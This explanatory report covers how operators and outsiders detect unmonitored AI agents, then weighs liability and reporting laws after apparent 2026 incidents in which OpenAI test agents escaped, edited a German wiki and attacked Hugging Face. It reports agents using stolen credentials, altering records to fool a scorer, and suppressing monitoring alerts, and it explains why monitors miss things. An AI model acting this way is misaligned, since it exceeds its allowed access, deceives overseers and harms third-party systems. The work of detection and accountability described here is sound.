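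## How unnoticed agents are found

An operator can check whether a known agent is keeping to its task by reading the agent's transcript. Someone looking for an unknown agent has no transcript and may not know which computer to examine. They have to start from a side effect, such as a login at an odd hour or a strange edit to a web page, and trace it back to the agent. Hugging Face and the people who run the German wiki had to discover somebody else's agents, which is much harder than watching one's own, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

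| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Which agents should exist, and who runs them | Agents that nobody registered | The organisation using the agents |
| Records of accounts and credentials | Which programs have access, and who granted it | Whether a person or an agent was using a person's account | The network owner |
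| Network traffic | Which machines contact an AI company's models | Agents whose model runs inside the network | The network owner, and AI and cloud companies |
| Computing bills | Use that nobody can explain | Use within a budget that somebody approved | Whoever pays |
| Traces on public websites | What agents wrote or requested there | Anything on private systems | Anyone who looks |

### Inventories and identities

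An organisation needs a list of its registered agents before it can identify unregistered ones. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand explain how to keep such a list in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD’s ACSC, 2026). The guidance recommends that developers give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation should keep a trusted registry of these identities and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Its systems should deny access to any agent or key that is not in the registry.

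Suppose the registry lists 40 agents, but the systems show 43 agents' keys in use. The security team then has three unregistered agents to ask about. Denying access to unregistered agents may work faster, because they will fail and whoever relied on them will probably complain.

Neither step catches an agent that works through an employee's own account. But when an employee clicks "allow" on a request for access, the system usually records which program got the access, what it can do and who approved it. The security company Huntress reports in *AI Agent Security Risks* that it found OpenClaw agents among the approved applications in organisations' Microsoft systems. Some had permissions as broad as those of an administrator's tools, including permission to change how people log in. In many cases a single employee had given the agent access to a mailbox or calendar with one click, and nobody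 had reviewed what that allowed. Huntress gives no figures, and its guide advertises a product that compiles inventories of such applications. Huntress also points out that agents arrive through browser extensions, programming tools and scripts, so a list based on official purchases soon goes out of date.

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC again recommended giving each agent a distinct identity, with short-lived credentials where possible. Such credentials can also help people find unnoticed agents, because an agent whose key expires every hour has to request a new one each time, and each request can leave a record.

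The NCSC also wants organisations to log and monitor agents as part of their normal security operations. In the May guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners argue against making AI security a separate discipline, because agents are software running on computers and networks and face many of the same threats as other software. This is sensible for an organisation that already has a security team, although a team used to human intruders will have to learn what agents normally do.

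An identity shows which agent acted, but not whether it should have. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with wide access to an organisation's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's name. The resulting logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". The agencies therefore recommend comparing an agent's stated intentions with its behaviour, and checking its reports against separate logs the agent cannot write to.

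### Looking from outside

Outsiders can't consult a company's registry or read its logs. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems operating outside human control. It draws on open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, and cyber threat intelligence, the study of attackers' tools and habits. After reviewing the literature, the researchers interviewed 14 practitioners, including security engineers and human rights investigators, and promised not to name them. Most of the evidence comes from these interviews, so the paper's ratings are expert opinions rather than measured rates of detection.

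The researchers list 12 observable traces and rate each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. They would prioritize three methods.

One method is to collect conversations with AI systems that users have published. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected more than 183,000 transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, with nearly five times as many in the last month as in the first. But users can only publish transcripts they have, so this method is poorly suited to finding agents that nobody is watching.

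Another way to find unnoticed agents is to look for unexpected connections between machines, especially traffic to the companies that run the most capable models. An agent that uses such a model must contact it in every round of its loop, and only a few cloud providers host these models. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable point of detection currently available. If a payroll server that has never used AI starts contacting a model provider every ten seconds, its owner should find out why. The same traffic is much weaker evidence on a programmer's laptop, where several approved tools may contact the provider all day.

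Bollinger and colleagues write that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access. That is hard to reconcile with their observation that cloud providers and model companies are the ones who can see it, and they ask those companies to share data with independent monitors. They also suggest looking for anomalies in computing bills, which are much less detailed than traffic logs but which someone has a reason to check every month.

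Their other priority is to compare what a system reports to its operators with what it does. The experts they interviewed most trusted two warning signs: an agent does far more than its task requires, or it uses very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. OpenAI's agents showed both when they attacked Hugging Face.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detection from open sources is partly feasible and worth building now, but that it can't by itself reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They propose an international network of monitors that is independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry. They published the paper on 23 June 2026, the day after the busiest week of posting on DseWiki ended, and noted that there were no confirmed incidents on which to test their methods.

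### How investigators traced the wiki agents

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* explains that Von Arx's group had to make an educated guess about whose agents had written on the German wiki. OpenAI later confirmed the guess.

Once the group published its data, other people could use it to search for more agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing new sites within hours. According to Axios, he had given the data to his AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and reused phrases.

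Other investigators, according to Satter and Seetharaman, looked for strings of data from the German wiki that also appeared on other sites at around the same time, for similar usernames, and for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. They traced some of the activity to internet addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure.

Some of these clues are much stronger than others. A long string of apparently random characters is very unlikely to appear on two unrelated sites by chance. A username such as "OpenAIResearcher" is weaker evidence because anyone can type it. An Azure address is also weaker, because it could belong to any of many customers. All of these clues are more convincing in posts from before 4 September, when hardly anyone knew there was anything to imitate. A matching post from June is unlikely to be a hoax, but one from October might be.

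Agents can also leave traces on sites where they post no messages. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found agents' queries in the public log at Vanderbilt University. The agents had used other people's access keys to query an FBI crime-statistics service. The service's figures are public, and the researchers stress that the agents did not hack a private FBI database. Other investigators found more than 100 messages that agents working on the Iowa question had left on simple text-sharing sites.

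All these searches started from known agents, so they mostly find more agents of the same kind. Agents from another company, working on other questions, might not match anything in the data.

The searches also partly test Bollinger and colleagues' ratings. The speed of the posts helped Von Arx's group, but Bollinger and colleagues rate inhuman pace as a low-value signal because it is easy to mimic. Matching names, phrases and cloud providers is close to what they call statistical fingerprinting, which they rate as medium. They rate traffic to model providers as high, but it apparently played no part in the searches. The ratings may still be right for agents that try to avoid detection. Many of the wiki agents had names that pointed to OpenAI, so simple clues were enough to find them.

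### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that an automatic detector checks every agent session on a large network, and that one session in 10,000 is unauthorised. The detector flags 99% of the unauthorised sessions, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the authorised ones. Over a million sessions, it produces these results:

| | Unauthorised | Authorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
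| Alerts | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

Only about one alert in 100 is real (99 of 10,098). The detector is rarely wrong about any given session, but there are so many authorised sessions that false alerts far outnumber real ones. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 210 eight-hour days to check them all.

Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps, because even if it caught every unauthorised session, only 100 of its 10,099 alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% helps far more. It leaves about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of all alerts are real. An operator can get the same improvement by checking only certain sessions, such as long runs on hard tasks. If one in 100 of those sessions were unauthorised, about half of the original detector's alerts would be real.

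Large groups of agents are easier to discover than this calculation suggests, because an investigator needs to catch only one member. A detector that misses 99% of unauthorised sessions but almost never raises a false alarm would still have a better than 99.9% chance of flagging at least one agent in a group of 1,200 (1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰). This assumes that the detector's misses are independent. Agents that run on the same model may all escape detection for the same reason, which would lower the chance.

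Because 99 of every 100 alerts from the first detector are false alarms, even a conscientious analyst could easily get into the habit of dismissing them unread, and would then dismiss the real ones too. This habit does not explain OpenAI's decision on 27 June, because the staff on call did investigate that alert. But people who are used to false alarms may also need more persuading that a real alert justifies stopping work.

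### Ordinary agents that resemble attackers

False alarms may become more common as more people use agents, because ordinary agents now do things that once suggested an intruder. *When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, 2026) examined a week of data in June from the Windows computers of Sophos' customers and found that coding agents were setting off rules written to catch attackers. Measured by the number of machines affected, 56% of the activity that Sophos' software blocked involved access to passwords or other credentials.

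In one case, Sophos' software blocked an agent that was trying to download the programming language Python from its official website. The agent tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a different tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos notes that this kind of switching used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. This makes them hard to tell from intruders. Sophos describes the change as small so far. It plans to adjust some of its rules but keep others, because some of the activity is risky whether a person or an agent does it.

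*Codex Red*, the security company Huntress's own account of a spring 2026 case, describes how this confused an investigation of a single computer. A programmer was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build two web applications. On 19 March, the programmer complained to Codex that the computer's fans were very loud. The cause was a hidden cryptocurrency miner that may have been there since 2024. Codex suggested slowing the processor, and the programmer was delighted: "Silent. Perfect. Resolved." The miner was still running, and Codex had removed the only sign of it that the programmer had noticed.

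A few hours later, the programmer installed Huntress' monitoring software, which soon began to raise alerts. Attackers triggered some of them, and Huntress eventually identified at least two groups of attackers on the machine. Codex triggered others. One of its commands only checked whether an application was responding, but an attacker surveying the machine might have written something similar. The programmer was also asking Codex to hunt for the intruders, which produced more commands that looked suspicious.

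Huntress explains in the second part that its analysts told the two apart by matching Codex's session logs and the programmer's chat history with the times of the alerts. A command was harmless if it resulted from something the programmer had asked for. This matching took a long time and became harder in April, when attackers deleted more than 40 log files and the analysts had to rely on what Huntress' software had already recorded.

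The Huntress case shows that an alert about an agent can be impossible to interpret without knowing what somebody asked the agent to do. Huntress could find that out only because the logs were on its customer's computer. Huntress also concluded that AI can't replace human analysts, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells monitoring by human analysts.

### The limits of attention

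Even an excellent detector depends on somebody reading its alerts. In the calculation above, the detector flags 99 of the 100 unauthorised sessions. If tired analysts properly examine only half the alerts, they will recognise about 50 of those sessions, which is no better than if the detector had missed half of them.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' logs are often huge and repetitive. Shorter logs and automatic filters would help, but it may be harder to keep reviewers attentive as agents prove useful. Bollinger and colleagues add that operators then gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A detector that looks only for unusual behaviour might miss this handover, because the agent may be behaving as it always has.

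They conclude that monitors should also watch how people respond to an agent. For instance, an organisation could record how long reviewers take to approve each request. If the typical time falls from a minute to two seconds while the requests remain just as complicated, the approvals are no longer evidence that anyone has read the requests.

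## Who answers for an agent that nobody was watching

Helmut Leitner hosts the German wiki and five other wikis that OpenAI's agents used. In September he told Satter and Seetharaman that it was important not to blame the AI, which had only done what it was created to do, and that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind it". He is right at least in that nobody can sue an agent or send it to prison. It is harder to say what those people did wrong, because many laws depend on what a person knew or intended. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to write on the wiki, or to have known about it for the first four weeks.

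A company can know things only through its employees, so it is harder to establish what the company knew when the knowledge is as scattered as it was at OpenAI. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. By that method, OpenAI probably knew about both of its agents' message boards by 27 June. Other courts have been wary of the method, particularly for crimes that require intent, because it could make a company guilty when no one in it had a guilty mind.

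### Intent, negligence and strict liability

A claim based on intent would probably fail in the wiki case because OpenAI meant the agents only to read the web, not write to it. The claim would be stronger if staff had learned of the edits and let them continue, but the edits nearly stopped after OpenAI apparently found them. Only the last burst of edits, in early July, would be awkward for the company.

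Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against harm that one could have foreseen. The wiki's operator would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the edits, only that a careful company would have prevented them or noticed them sooner. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

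where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaning up took 20 hours at each of 24 sites and that an hour is worth $50. The loss is then $24,000. If the chance of such an episode was one in two, P × L is $12,000, which would pay an engineer to read transcripts for only a short time. On these figures OpenAI was not negligent. But reading transcripts would also have guarded against much worse harms, including the attack on Hugging Face, and including those makes the loss far larger. The result therefore depends heavily on which harms a court counts.

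The operator would also have practical problems. The best evidence of carelessness is in OpenAI's own records, and few people would sue a company on another continent over some lost evenings.

Under strict liability, a person pays for harm no matter how careful they were. Courts have long applied it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. The wiki's operator would only have to show that the agents were OpenAI's and that they caused the damage. This rule is well suited to agents that run unobserved, because liability doesn't depend on what anybody knew.

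It is less clear that the law provides for strict liability here. Florida claimed strict liability in a suit it filed against OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that suit is about ChatGPT, a product that people use. A revised European directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extends no-fault liability for defective products to software and covers some destroyed data. However, it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it might not cover a model that OpenAI was still testing.

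The choice of liability standard also affects how hard operators look for stray agents. If liability depends on knowledge, an operator may be safer not looking. Strict liability removes that advantage, but only when victims can trace the agents to their operator. If victims trace one incident in four, an operator can expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm its agents cause. An operator that gives its agents clear names and keeps good logs will pay more often than one that doesn't, which discourages both practices.

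OpenAI both developed and operated the wiki agents, so there was only one company to hold responsible. If a customer had downloaded an open-weight model and set it to do research, the developer could say it had known nothing about the task, and the customer could say they had not trained the model to get around restrictions. Reid and colleagues sort the risks of interacting agents by who is in a position to act on them, and accept that no existing actor is in a position to act on some. The open internet, where no central authority governs the agents, is the hardest of their three settings.

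### What the Morris case settled

Robert Tappan Morris was also responsible for a program that did more than he intended. He was the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The provision he broke made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation if this prevented others from using them and caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access.

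The appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had released a program he had written to enter computers he had no right to use, so it was no defence that the program copied itself far more than he expected. He also argued that he had accounts on some of the machines and had only exceeded what those accounts allowed. The court answered that the worm had misused ordinary mail and directory programs to get in, and had guessed passwords to reach machines where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

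By the time the worm did most of its damage, Morris didn't know where it was and couldn't stop it. The court could still hold him responsible because he had deliberately released it while he was in control. The same reasoning would apply easily to the attackers in the Symantec case, who gave a hijacked model a goal and up to 100,000 steps to pursue it. They intended the break-ins, even if they never knew which computers the agent would choose.

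The Morris case does not transfer well to OpenAI. Morris intended the unauthorised access, whereas OpenAI had only given the wiki agents a research task. Congress has rewritten the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act several times since, but its provisions on damage still require that someone intentionally gained access or knowingly sent out harmful code. The wiki also let anyone edit its pages, so most of the agents' edits may not have been unauthorised access. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used stolen credentials, which was plainly unauthorised access, but no person is known to have intended it.

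### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His theory handles the lack of intention roughly as the Morris court did, by relying on an earlier decision that people did make. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in networks and might take deceptive or destructive actions to finish a task. It says the company tested the models without the safeguards it puts on its public ones, in an environment with known flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. If that is right, it doesn't matter that nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack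 while it was happening.

California claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains as interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. The state also claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly by telling the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring. The deception claim may be easier to prove because it depends on what the company promised and did, not on the agents' goals.

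Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. OpenAI could argue that hardly anyone would have predicted this particular attack, which is probably true, but it was easy to foresee that agents in a hacking test might hack something outside the test. OpenAI's decision to restart the test on 7 July, after agents had already taken over its software store, will also be hard to defend.

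At least one detail in the complaint is doubtful. The state writes that OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff discovered the loss of control themselves after the alert on 19 July. The report's version is slightly more favourable to the company.

The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. Without the full list, outsiders can't tell how serious the other incidents were, or how either side decided what counts as losing control.

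California's demands include an order against unfair practices, repayment of money that people lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). The total could be far higher if the court counted one for every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more to the company than the money.

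OpenAI responded that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned activity, citing its technical report, the outside investigation, stronger safeguards and notices to affected organisations. It also said that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This is partly fair, since tests by Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems. But if every major lab had identified the problem before July, the attack was more foreseeable.

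No court has yet ruled on any of this, but states other than California are also asking questions. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a suit over the attack by a nonprofit law group, which argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and did not rein them in.

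### What the reporting laws cover

A lawsuit comes after the harm, while reporting laws are supposed to get information to the authorities sooner. American states have begun to pass such laws for developers of the most capable models. California's is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
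| What starts the clock | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The developer determines that one has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) starts the reporting deadline when a developer "discovers" an incident, so the deadline never starts for activity that nobody has noticed. The law does not define "discovers", and it is unclear who has to make the discovery. If an engineer sees something odd but doesn't recognise it as an incident, or recognises it and tells nobody senior, the company could argue that it hasn't discovered anything yet.

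New York's wording is better on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours can start once a developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief, even if nobody has reached a conclusion. The responders who found a message board on 27 June and let the test continue had arguably learned such facts. But the 72 hours don't start until somebody learns them, so an operator that leaves its logs unread can keep failing to report without breaking the law.

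The bigger obstacle in California is the definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four things:

- access to a model's weights, or changes to them, without authorisation, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
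- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This nearly describes the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars. Only the item on deception applies without actual harm. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out deceptive behaviour, but the July test measured hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. The agents did alter records, mostly to fool the scorer. A court would have to decide whether a scorer is one of the developer's controls, and whether fooling it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer decides this before any court does, and has good reasons to answer no.

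A clearer example may have come in October, when OpenAI reported, according to Boone, that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

The wiki edits would be very hard to fit into any of the four. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said in September that no transparency law passed so far in the United States would cover such events (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

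The duty also covers unreleased models. California asks whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, and a company counts as a developer as soon as it begins training one. But a "frontier model" is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any reinforcement learning, and a model partway through training might not have reached that figure yet. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says that New York asks for the same information about internal use and that private citizens can't sue under the act.

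California's reports and penalties would do little for a network owner. A developer reports to the state, and SB 53 does not require it to tell the people whose systems its agents used. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials will publish only an anonymised summary each year, beginning in 2027. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million, against a large developer that fails to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences the reports will have. New York's legislators say in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that their act gives wider access to such reports.

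The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, as similar to New York's law. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of large developers, once a year from 2028. An audit might find activity that no one at the company has discovered and that a duty to report discoveries would therefore not cover.

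### What OpenAI said about the wiki

Any assessment of how OpenAI handled the wiki episode depends heavily on when the company discovered it. The outside researchers think someone at the company found the agents' posts on 21 June. Seetharaman and Satter, writing on 4 September, cite two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if the staff who stopped the agents in June didn't tell senior officials until later, much as happened with the message board in the software store.

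If the wiki episode had counted as an incident, and if OpenAI discovered it on 21 June, a report would have been due in California by 6 July, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. New York's deadline would have been 24 June if its act had been in force. If the company discovered the episode only when senior officials did, a report filed on time could still have come too late. A confidential report also would not have prompted volunteers to search the web for more agents, as publication did in September.

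When Reuters asked about the episode, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Four people told Reuters that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate agents' activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that attack. This is a reasonable explanation for leaving the wiki out of that report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere.

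After the story appeared, OpenAI confirmed the episode, described it as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. According to Nolan, the company did not say what it had known or when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked whether OpenAI knew of any similar incidents. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

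On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. Receiving a report falls short of a formal inquiry. Nolan reports that the EU's AI Act gives companies with the most capable general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. A report that arrived before the news broke would suggest that a legal duty had worked where voluntary disclosure had not, but one that arrived afterwards would show very little.

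OpenAI promised in September to publish a framework for reporting misalignment in training, testing and use. By November it said it had created one. A voluntary framework could cover events that the state laws leave out, like the wiki edits, and the company could adopt it much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But OpenAI can change it, or decide that an event doesn't qualify. Johnston would prefer to extend the existing laws to every company.

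### Evaluators inside the companies

A company is less likely to miss an incident or keep quiet about it if outside evaluators already work there. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

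These terms are an improvement on the summer's investigation, which began weeks after the attack and covered only questions that OpenAI had agreed to. An evaluator who is in place before an attack can see an alert in time for someone to act on it. If the evaluator tells the company about stray agents, the company can no longer say that it hasn't discovered them, and a reporting deadline may start to run. But a narrow scope could exclude the important alert from the evaluator's work, and the company would normally still decide whether to stop a run.

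Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but the evaluators are less independent. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't remove one. As in the summer's investigation, the evaluators are there because the company has agreed to have them. OpenAI can only ask evaluators to delay publication, but an evaluator that hopes to renew its agreement may find the request hard to refuse.

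California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that it does not protect outside evaluators. A company that ended its agreement with an evaluator because the evaluator talked to the state would not break that part of the law.

The audits in Illinois will be compulsory, but auditors will still depend somewhat on developers if developers choose and pay them, as companies do with their financial auditors. An annual audit would also come six months after an incident on average, and most of the agents described here would have stopped long before then.
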